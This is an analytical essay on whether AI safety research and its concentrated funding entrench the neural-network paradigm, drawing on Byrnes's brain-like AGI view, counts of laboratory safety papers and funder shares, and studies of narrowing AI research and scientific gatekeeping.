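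*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* states the extreme view in its title. On this view, language models may well lack the hidden, goal-driven planner that safety theorists fear, but this only shows that they are not the kind of system that will become AGI. The view may be right, but it is hard to test because its supporters can treat any reassuring result as a sign that researchers studied the wrong system.

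### Preparing for a shift or preventing one

If lessons about neural networks won't carry over to a new paradigm, research on them may be wasted, and safety researchers should spread their effort over several paradigms. But everyone would also be unprepared for the new paradigm, which is a reason to stay with the old one.

The choice between these conclusions depends on whether anyone can prevent or delay the shift. Suppose the paradigm has a chance *p* of changing before AI becomes dangerous, and the change would do extra harm *H* because nobody is ready. Work that lowers the chance by *d* reduces the expected harm by *dH*. Preparation that would remove a fraction *f* of the harm reduces it by *pfH*. Prevention is therefore the better use of effort only if *d* is greater than *pf*. For example, if the chance of a shift is 50 per cent and preparation would remove a fifth of the harm, prevention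 is better only if it lowers the chance to below 40 per cent.

Safety research is probably too small to change industry's direction by that much. But if nobody can usefully prepare for an unknown kind of AI, *f* is close to zero and even a little prevention is worth more. The calculation also assumes that keeping the current paradigm is safer. People who share MIRI's view that current methods lead to extinction would set *H* near zero, since they expect disaster either way.

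In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to estimate how soon a shift might come. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. One version gives a thing that has lasted *T* years a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. The transformer design behind language models was nine years old in 2026, so it had a 9/12 chance of lasting three more years, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance by 2029. The same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as deep learning itself within about five years. The estimate is crude and depends on which past advances one counts, but it makes an early shift hard to dismiss.

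Alexander also thinks that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to try the proposals they already have and, within months, to give the best one all the computing power they had built up for language models. If he is right, companies are preserving the paradigm for commercial reasons, much as DeepMind's continuation assumption implies, and safety researchers can add little to its entrenchment. A shift would also be sudden and at full scale, so preparing for it would be more valuable.

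### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a new paradigm whatever safety researchers prefer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI", which would learn roughly as a human brain does. His main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome. Yet humans went from living on the savannah to building rockets without any change in that design. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence that nobody has found yet.

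He thinks this algorithm would need so little computation that a single gaming graphics card could train it to human level. Once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take at most another 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of people or groups could then build one, so rules for large data centres would help only slightly. He also expects such a system to be more dangerous than a language model. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people, while a brain-like system would get its ability from reinforcement learning and planning, which tend to produce ruthless agents.

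If Byrnes is right, safety campaigns against language models can backfire. He observes that researchers who want to replace language models already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness", and can tell campaigners that they are all on the same side. He believes most of these researchers are sincere. Even so, safety money meant to support alternatives in general could end up supporting the most dangerous one.

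Byrnes wants safety researchers to prepare while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant, which they can do because brains are already available to study. He studies how the brain's reward system gives people their social instincts, hoping to design a reward that would make an AI system care about people. In terms of the calculation above, he thinks *d* is close to zero and *f* is not.

Much of this depends on language models falling short. Early in 2026, Byrnes told Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he'd had to predict them. He had also stopped saying that they would plateau, since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. But he still thought that they struggled in territory no human had explored. That has become harder to believe now that AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had failed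 to prove for decades. His test for AGI goes well beyond mathematics, though, since it requires an AI to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

Even if the shift comes, stronger language models might help people prepare for it. Byrnes welcomes such help but expects the models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He may well be underestimating them, given what they have done in mathematics.

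Byrnes also thinks that a new paradigm will struggle for attention and money until it can do something that language models can't. If so, the success of language models is already delaying the systems he fears, and each new thing language models learn to do makes it harder for a new paradigm to stand out. The benefit of this delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare. By his estimate, fewer than one in twenty people in AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to come from something other than language models.

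## How narrow AI safety research is

Four factual disputes underlie the four positions: how narrow safety research is, what has narrowed AI research as a whole, what concentrated funding does to a field, and whether a field gains more from focus than it loses. The first should be the easiest to settle, because it is mostly a matter of counting. Several people have counted papers, projects or grants and found considerable concentration. But nearly all of them sorted the work by topic, such as interpretability or robustness, while the argument about entrenchment is about kinds of AI.

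### What the leading laboratories publish

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected the safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each of the 80 papers they found into the category that fitted it best.

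Human feedback accounted for 31 papers, or 39 per cent. This category covers RLHF and attempts to extend it to work that people struggle to judge, for example by having one model grade another against written principles. Another 19 papers (24 per cent) were on mechanistic interpretability, 10 on robustness, and 9 on testing models for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 included two on safety by design. There were no papers in the categories for the safety of several AI systems interacting and the control of models that may be misaligned.

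This evidence is limited for several reasons. Delaney and colleagues chose the three companies because they lead in building very large models, so we would expect their safety teams to study such models. The companies also don't publish all their research. Publishing interpretability research does them little harm, but publishing some research on defending models would help attackers, so interpretability may make up a larger share of the published papers than of the companies' safety research as a whole. Finally, Delaney and colleagues drew their categories from expert advice and from existing agendas and surveys, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Critch and Krueger's agenda. A kind of research that no agenda mentioned could easily have had no category of its own.

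The count is also more than two years old, and topics become popular quickly. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, according to Manifund. Multi-agent safety is one of the topics on which the three companies had published nothing.

### Broader definitions of safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found a much more varied field, mainly because they drew on different sources. They searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates, after rejecting papers that had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They finished searching on 1 November 2023.

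The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training examples that make a classifier learn badly. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, safe exploration or monitoring deployed systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together, and one cluster included support vector machines and random forests. A support vector machine separates two categories by drawing the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Neither is a neural network, so safety research in this wider sense covers more than one technique.

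This only partly answers the critics. Support vector machines and random forests are useful for classifying inputs, but hardly anyone proposes them as a route to general machine intelligence. The search may also have missed some alternatives. The search terms included several types of machine learning but no type of symbolic AI, so a paper on a safe logical planner would have turned up only if it also described the planner as AI. The review also left out most preprints and all discussion on specialist forums, so it probably missed much of the work on agent foundations and much of what the laboratories publish.

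The two reviews are therefore largely compatible. Laboratories' safety research can be narrow even if engineers elsewhere are making many kinds of systems more reliable. Anyone who cites the laboratory figures as evidence about "AI safety" should say that they are defining the field narrowly. That definition may still be the right one for the argument about entrenchment, because the critics are mostly concerned with the laboratories and the organisations that share their funders.

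Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured narrowness by looking at who works with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By "ethics" they mean research on present harms such as biased decisions. Of the selected papers, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609 covered both.

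Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7 per cent.

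The 83.1 per cent probably overstates the divide, because of how Roytburg and Miller seem to have calculated it. They report that safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, which is about 2.77 for every one with an ethics researcher. For ethics researchers the figure is 68.2 per cent, or about 2.14 to one. These combine as

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831,

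which matches the published figure exactly and leaves no room for anyone who works on both subjects. Yet 51 per cent of the authors on the map had a mixed record. The calculation apparently ignores the half of the community most likely to connect the camps.

Safety researchers and ethics researchers can both spend their whole careers on language models, so more collaboration between them would widen the range of concerns the field studies but not necessarily the range of AI systems.

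### Who pays

The money for safety research is also concentrated. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists 13 funders of AI safety, which together expect to give about $1.85 billion that year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 10.8% |
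| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 3.5% |
| Seven others | about 32 | 138 | 7.5% |

A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share and add up the squares. The answer is 1 if a single funder gives everything. Dividing 1 by the answer gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. For 2026 the sum is

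0.540² + 0.135² + 0.108² + 0.054² + 0.054² + 0.035² + … ≈ 0.33,

so the 13 funders are about as concentrated as three equal ones. Coefficient Giving's share alone contributes 0.29.

The same calculation for 2025 gives about 0.54, or roughly two equal funders. If the forecasts are right, the money is becoming less concentrated even though Coefficient Giving plans to more than double its spending, because the other funders expect to increase theirs from about $157 million to $852 million. Some of that growth is very uncertain. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate based partly on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising. By November the foundation had not published a list of them.

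Some money also appears in the table twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that is one of the seven others and makes its own small grants. Some funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, also on the list. Grouping the money by donor in these cases raises the index to about 0.35.

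A larger uncertainty is how much of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for AI safety, since the organisation describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general. The grants in the relevant parts of its public database, plus three large ones it announced elsewhere, total about $527 million so far in 2026. If that were the figure for the whole year, the index would fall to 0.21, the same as if there were between four and five funders of equal size. Coefficient Giving would still be more than twice as large as any other funder on the list.

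Much of the money pays for policy work, training and communications rather than technical research, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare. The table leaves out government funding and whatever AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Researchers at universities and small non-profits depend heavily on the funders in the table, while a researcher at Anthropic may not depend on them at all.

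### Evaluations in 2024

A single call for proposals can make a year's funding look extremely concentrated in one topic. In the autumn of 2024, someone went through the public grants database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and found $28 million in technical safety grants for that year. By this count, about $19 million (68 per cent) went to evaluations and benchmarks, and technical funding for everything else had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

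The 68 per cent figure seems roughly right for the grants then in the database, but it is a poor guide to what the funder wanted over the longer term. The person who made the count sorted most grants by their names alone. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff agreed that much of the past year's technical money had gone to evaluations, through a dedicated call, but pointed out that the year had two months left and that some approved grants were not yet online. The incomplete data also makes the fall since 2022 look steeper than it was. Grants for training new researchers were mostly in a separate programme.

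Staffing was another limit. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had too few people to make as many of these grants as it should have. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. In its later *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a much wider list of topics, so the share for evaluations could change a great deal within a year.

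This change matters less for entrenchment than it might seem. Money moved from testing language models to interpreting them funds a different topic, and perhaps different people, but it still funds research on large neural networks.

### Wealth that depends on AI companies

Safety funders' money may also depend on the commercial success of the current paradigm. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic has since gone public.

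Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. Employees of the laboratories and the OpenAI Foundation plainly have much of their wealth in AI, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn do too. One person Chen consulted thought the chance of such a crash was "not that low".

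If neural networks stopped improving, researchers would have their best reason in years to try something else. But AI companies would probably also lose much of their value, leaving safety donors with less to give, so money for alternatives could run short.

Some funders have tried to separate their grants from the industry's profits. Coefficient Giving says that when it invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to a malaria charity by default. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules reduce conflicts of interest, but they don't remove them for a fund whose donors are rich because of AI.

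### What a direct measure would count

Safety papers can cover several topics while nearly all concerning one kind of AI. Sorted by topic, the 80 laboratory papers score 0.24 on the index used for funders, equivalent to about four equal topics, which is narrow but far from uniform. If the two papers on safety by design concerned some other kind of AI and the remaining 78 all concerned neural networks, the index by kind of AI would be about 0.95, equivalent to barely more than one paradigm. Delaney, Guest and Williams did not sort the papers this way, so the 78 is a guess, though probably a fair one given what these companies build.

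Theoretical research can also be about neural networks. ILIAD, one of the smaller funders that Manifund describes, supports foundational research on alignment and recently put out a call for theoretical research on ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. A count by topic would group such work with agent foundations under "theory", though of the two, only agent foundations is independent of how engineers build the system.

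Training programmes raise the same difficulty. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), treats each fellowship project as a senior researcher's bet. Garg collected projects and mentors' listings from four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. This is a sensible way to find out which topics newcomers will learn, and it may show changes earlier than published papers do. But the themes don't necessarily show what kind of AI a project is about.

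One of the 137 projects that SPAR listed for spring 2026, led from the University of California, Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags it with alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so one project on one kind of system falls under three topics. Another project is about screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules, and it isn't primarily about any kind of AI system.

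The count closest to what critics need is from 2020, when Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used research and media documents from AI Topics, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to see which artefacts and techniques safety research dealt with. They concluded that the research leaned heavily towards certain paradigms and did too little to anticipate more capable systems. This supports the charge of narrowness, but the count was made before ChatGPT, at a time when most safety experiments were on reinforcement learning agents. The favoured techniques then were probably somewhat different from today's. If so, safety researchers moved from one narrow focus to another as the most impressive systems changed, as one would expect if they follow industry.

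A more recent estimate, from advice to people applying to safety programmes, is that more than 80 per cent of full-time safety researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments with transformers. This is one person's guess, but it does estimate the relevant quantity.

A proper count would go through papers, projects and grants and record at least three things about each:

- The technique behind the AI system that the researchers studied. Work that assumes no particular technique, such as agent foundations, would need its own category.
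- Whether the result would still hold for a system built with a different technique. This takes judgement, so two people should classify each item separately and compare their answers.
- How many people worked on it and how much it cost. In a simple tally of papers, one mathematician's proof counts as much as an experiment that took a large team a year.

Some of the data already exist. Manifund's Trace database covers more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders since 2007. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt to list every organisation working on AI safety, with its staff and annual spending, for a report that MATS was expected to publish later that year. Neither source would be complete. Trace, for example, has itemised only 9 per cent of the estimated giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. But someone could classify a random sample of grants by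 technique in a few weeks.

The results would mean little without the same count for AI research in general. Suppose that 4 per cent of safety papers concerned alternatives to neural networks, against 2 per cent of all AI papers. Safety research would be very narrow, but twice as varied in this respect as AI research in general, which critics say it narrows. If the figures were reversed, the critics would have a better case, but they would still need to show that safety research had affected the rest of AI.

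To tell whether funders themselves narrow the field, one would also need to see the applications they reject. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round and funded 33 of them. If 10 per cent of the applications but only 3 per cent of the winners had proposed work on alternatives to neural networks, that would suggest that reviewers preferred neural networks or that the other proposals were worse. With only 33 winners, 3 per cent is a single project, so it would take several rounds to tell a preference from chance.

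## What narrowed AI research, and how much safety work could have contributed

Researchers have measured the variety of AI research in general more carefully than the variety of safety research. Their results help show when AI research narrowed, and therefore what could have narrowed it.

### The variety of topics

For *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos downloaded the 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint server arXiv by August 2020. They took about 89,000 articles from machine learning and other core AI categories, found the terms typical of them, and searched the remaining categories for articles that used those terms unusually often. They then used a topic model to group words that tended to occur in the same abstracts, which gave 750 topics. They discarded 193, mostly because the words were too general to be informative.

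They measured diversity in three ways. To illustrate them, suppose a field has only three topics: language, vision and logic. Researchers often combine language and vision in one article, so the distance between these topics is only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Logic is at a distance of 0.8 from both.

- **Balance** is how evenly papers are spread over the topics. One version is the index used above for safety funders, the sum of the squared shares. A lower number means more diversity.
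- **Weitzman diversity** depends on how different the topics are, whatever their size. To calculate it, one joins the closest topics first and adds up the distances at which they join. Language and vision join at 0.2 and logic joins them at 0.8, which makes 1.0 even if only a handful of people work on logic.
- **Rao–Stirling diversity** combines size and difference. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) gives the formula as Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*, where *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of two topics and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. With every pair counted in both orders, this is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

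| Share of papers on language, vision and logic | Balance (lower is more diverse) | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Measured by balance, a field that has abandoned logic entirely is more diverse than one in which a tenth of the papers are still about it. On the other two measures, the field that still has some logic papers is more diverse, which is closer to what critics of entrenchment worry about.

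Measured by balance and Rao–Stirling, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, but its diversity stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic model and equal samples of papers from each year. They again found mostly stagnation, with a decline in some versions. The OECD essay *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, which summarises the study, reports that diversity has "even started to decline", but only some of the results show this.

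AI research became more varied as deep learning took over, but the range of topics can grow even while the range of techniques shrinks. Applying neural networks to X-rays and then to traffic, for example, adds two topics and no technique. In the same data, topics typical of symbolic AI lost ground, and statistical methods outside deep learning also did, though to a lesser extent.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, estimated how many papers researchers published on each kind of machine learning from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks increased sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level. Those other methods therefore made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field, but people with the relevant skills were still publishing and could help to revive them.

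### Companies and elite universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 articles with and without an author employed by a company. The company articles were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips. Academics did relatively more work on medicine, law and search methods modelled on animal swarms.

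The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations' papers from 2018 to 2020 to see whether companies' research was still less diverse after allowing for how much they published. Their table marks the company effect as significant at the 10 per cent level or better in all 18, but in 11 the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is too small for that. Only five pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Half of the regressions include a separate adjustment for each organisation, which normally absorbs the effect of anything that never changes, such as being a company. Of the nine without this adjustment, only two pass the 5 per cent threshold.

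MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Google and Microsoft came out among the institutions with the narrowest research, though the margins of error were very wide. The four universities also collaborate the most with companies. Companies may be narrowing their partners' research, or the companies and universities may both attract people who want to work on the most fashionable methods.

Company research is also influential. Klinger and colleagues found that articles with a company author received about twice as many citations as those without, after controlling for year and topics. They describe their analysis as descriptive and leave the question of cause to later work.

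The Georgetown research centre CSET examined a decade of papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found that their priorities within AI differed considerably. This counts against the idea that companies all pursue the same research, but they can work in different subfields and still all rely on neural networks.

### Measurements since 2020

More recent studies also find concentration, though none repeats the same analysis. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 100,000 random pairs of computer science papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. They calculated the distance between the scientific terms in each pair, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. The average distance fell by about 0.0019 a year until 2022 and by 0.0011 a year afterwards. These declines are small, but two random papers share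 few terms to begin with, and the averages for physics and mathematics hardly changed.

Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. But they measured all of computer science. If AI became a larger share of the field, papers would become more alike on average even if AI research stayed as varied as before.

The rise of language models is easier to see. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers accepted at major conferences. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the number of papers about large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Across all the conferences in the study, language models overtook reinforcement learning as the largest topic in 2024.

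Counts like these may make the older approaches look weaker than they are. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) examines 150 topics in AI research and finds that journals give more space to fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences favour robotics and deep learning. Counting only conference papers therefore misses some of the continuing work on other approaches.

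### Chips, benchmarks and company money

The main explanations for deep learning's dominance hardly involve safety research. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, whatever its merits. Most of the ingredients of deep learning existed by 1989. But training a neural network involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were bad at this. Graphics chips, designed for video games and films, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

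Symbolic AI was once lucky enough to fit the available tools. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Neural networks eventually overcame this disadvantage, so a poor fit with the available tools can hold an approach back for decades without ending it.

It may be harder now for a neglected approach to recover, because companies design chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two or three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to build for proven uses. Her example of a disadvantaged idea is capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips optimised for standard networks. Capsule networks are still neural networks, and a symbolic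 system might fit these chips even worse. Hooker admits, though, that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Koch and Peterson put more weight on benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems' accuracy. After AI disappointed its funders in the 1980s, the US government began to demand measurable progress. Benchmarks made progress easy to see, but they also rewarded caution, because researchers who need a better score soon do best to make small changes to the leading system. A system that is easier to explain or cheaper to run scores no higher unless it is also more accurate.

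In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival on the image benchmark ImageNet by more than 10 percentage points. Its design was nearly identical to one from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. In 2017, two prominent researchers complained that deep learning had become "alchemy" because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that preferring methods with good theory to methods with good results was like looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Wentworth uses the same comparison to criticize safety researchers.

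Benchmarks alone can't explain the narrowing. For about 25 years they coexisted with varied methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. These were all reasonably competitive with the small datasets and slow computers of the time. Benchmarks favoured deep learning only once better hardware and more data let it outperform the others. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, adds that deep learning also strengthened the role of benchmarks, because neural networks are so opaque that it is difficult to judge them by anything except their scores. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) also found that between 2015 and 2020 researchers increasingly relied on fewer benchmark datasets, from a few elite institutions.

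Once larger networks reliably got better scores, companies had the advantage. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this advantage in a *Science* article, which Eastwood summarises in *Study*. About 70 per cent of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in industry, compared with 20 per cent two decades earlier. Industry's models are on average 29 times larger than those of universities, and companies produce the largest model of the year 96 per cent of the time. Companies have a reason to keep scaling. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from more data and computation may shrink, but "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

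Companies probably narrowed AI research more through their tools, their citations and the people they hired than through the papers they published. The share of AI papers that the 15 most active companies contributed to fell from about a quarter between 2015 and 2019 to slightly less than a fifth in early 2020. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that academics who worked on deep learning were more likely than others to leave for industry. These departures may make universities more varied in the short run, but they also show students which skills companies pay for.

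These explanations fit together. Graphics chips helped neural networks win benchmarks, those wins attracted companies, and the companies paid for more chips and larger networks. This process resembles Arthur's model of lock-in and could have happened without any safety research.

### Whether safety work came early enough

AI research narrowed before there was much safety research, so safety research can't have caused the narrowing. Deep learning took off in 2013, and the diversity of AI research topics stopped growing in 2017. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, and OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models only in 2019. Open Philanthropy was making safety grants by 2016, but its call for deep learning projects came in 2021, years after neural networks had become dominant.

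The timing fits much better with safety work having contributed to later events. Papers on language models multiplied after 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a survey of more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, lists safety among the subjects that grew in this period. But safety research and research on language models could have grown together for the same reason, since researchers have more reason both to improve a product and to make it safe when millions of people use it.

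A move from other neural networks to language models also narrows research within the current paradigm. It may have made AI research less varied without taking anything from symbolic AI, which had already lost most of its standing. The dates therefore largely rule out safety research as the cause of neural networks' rise to dominance, but they can't show whether it has since helped keep them dominant.

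### Four hundred to one

Safety donors also spend far less than the companies. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports what four of them plan to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or 400 times the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give. If industry's direction depends on who pays, safety donors have almost no influence on it.

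The ratio is less decisive than it looks, partly because capital spending mostly buys buildings and equipment. For an academic, the relevant comparison is between safety funding and other research grants. According to Eastwood, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021. Safety donors expect to give more than that in 2026. Much of their money goes to policy work and training, and government budgets may have grown since 2021, but a university researcher could reasonably regard these donors as a major source of funds.

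Manifund's total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If this were even 1 per cent of the four companies' capital spending, it would be $7.4 billion, four times what the donors give. Counting it would make safety work look larger but also harder to separate from industry, because the companies choose what those teams study.

We also can't infer the effect of safety work from its cost. Suppose that a safety technique costs $20 million to develop and makes neural networks useful enough for the four companies to raise their capital spending by 1 per cent. That increase would be $7.4 billion, 370 times the technique's cost. RLHF is the obvious candidate for such a technique. Christiano's critic credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment, or 2 to 5 per cent of a year's total. If RLHF were responsible for all of it, the effect would be large for a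 small research project, but companies would still have made at least 95 per cent of that year's investment without it.

Standards and legitimacy could also have large effects for their cost, since writing a safety test is far cheaper than building a data centre. But there is still no good example of either one keeping out another kind of AI.

The critics have a stronger case if they compare safety giving with the budgets of alternative paradigms. Five per cent of what the donors expect to give in 2026 is about $92 million, more than ARIA's whole £59 million programme. Spending it on other paradigms would not slow Amazon's construction work, but it might keep several small fields going. The size of industry's budget is thus strong evidence that neural networks would dominate with or without safety money, but it is not evidence against the complaint that safety donors could have preserved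 some alternatives quite cheaply.

### Capital for other approaches

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion from investors who hope to profit from a neglected approach, which is roughly what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. If the current paradigm were completely locked in, investors would refuse to fund anything else. AMI Labs' funding is only about 0.14 per cent of the four companies' capital plans, but a young company doesn't need to match their spending to show that its idea works.

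The investment is better evidence about language models than about neural networks, since LeCun's designs also use neural networks. The company can run its experiments on the usual chips and hire people with the usual training, so its approach has in effect already won Hooker's hardware lottery. Investors may also have been backing LeCun himself, whose reputation few advocates of other approaches can match.

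A harder test would be a company whose method runs badly on graphics chips, as many logic-based programs probably would. It would have to accept slow experiments or pay for new hardware before it had much to show. If several such companies raised a billion dollars each, lock-in would look doubtful. If they failed to, we could not tell from the amounts raised whether investors had correctly judged the methods to be worse or had been put off by the cost of leaving the established hardware.

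## What concentrated funding and gatekeeping do to scientific diversity

Safety donors could probably afford to support a few alternatives. Whether they would choose good ones depends on how established people treat work unlike their own. There is little direct evidence about this in AI safety, but economists have studied it in medicine, which has detailed records of grants, papers and reviewers. Gatekeeping is control by established people or bodies over who is funded, published, hired or heard. It can narrow a field even if no gatekeeper intends it, and it matters more when funding is concentrated, because rejected applicants then have fewer funders to try.

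### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. They had received an average of about $16.6 million each from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

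Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that a star's laboratory published in the last five years of the star's life and collected the papers most similar to it in subject. They judged similarity by titles, abstracts and keywords, not by who had worked with whom. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year of the death. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had lived. Output in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the deaths.

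People who had written papers with the star then published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, and total output hardly changed. The extra papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited ones did not rise.

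Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its usual questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the star.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed out of the stars' fields because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Consistent with this, outsiders' output rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a highly cited star, but by only 4 per cent after the death of a less cited one. The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out by rejecting their papers or grant applications. Only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals.

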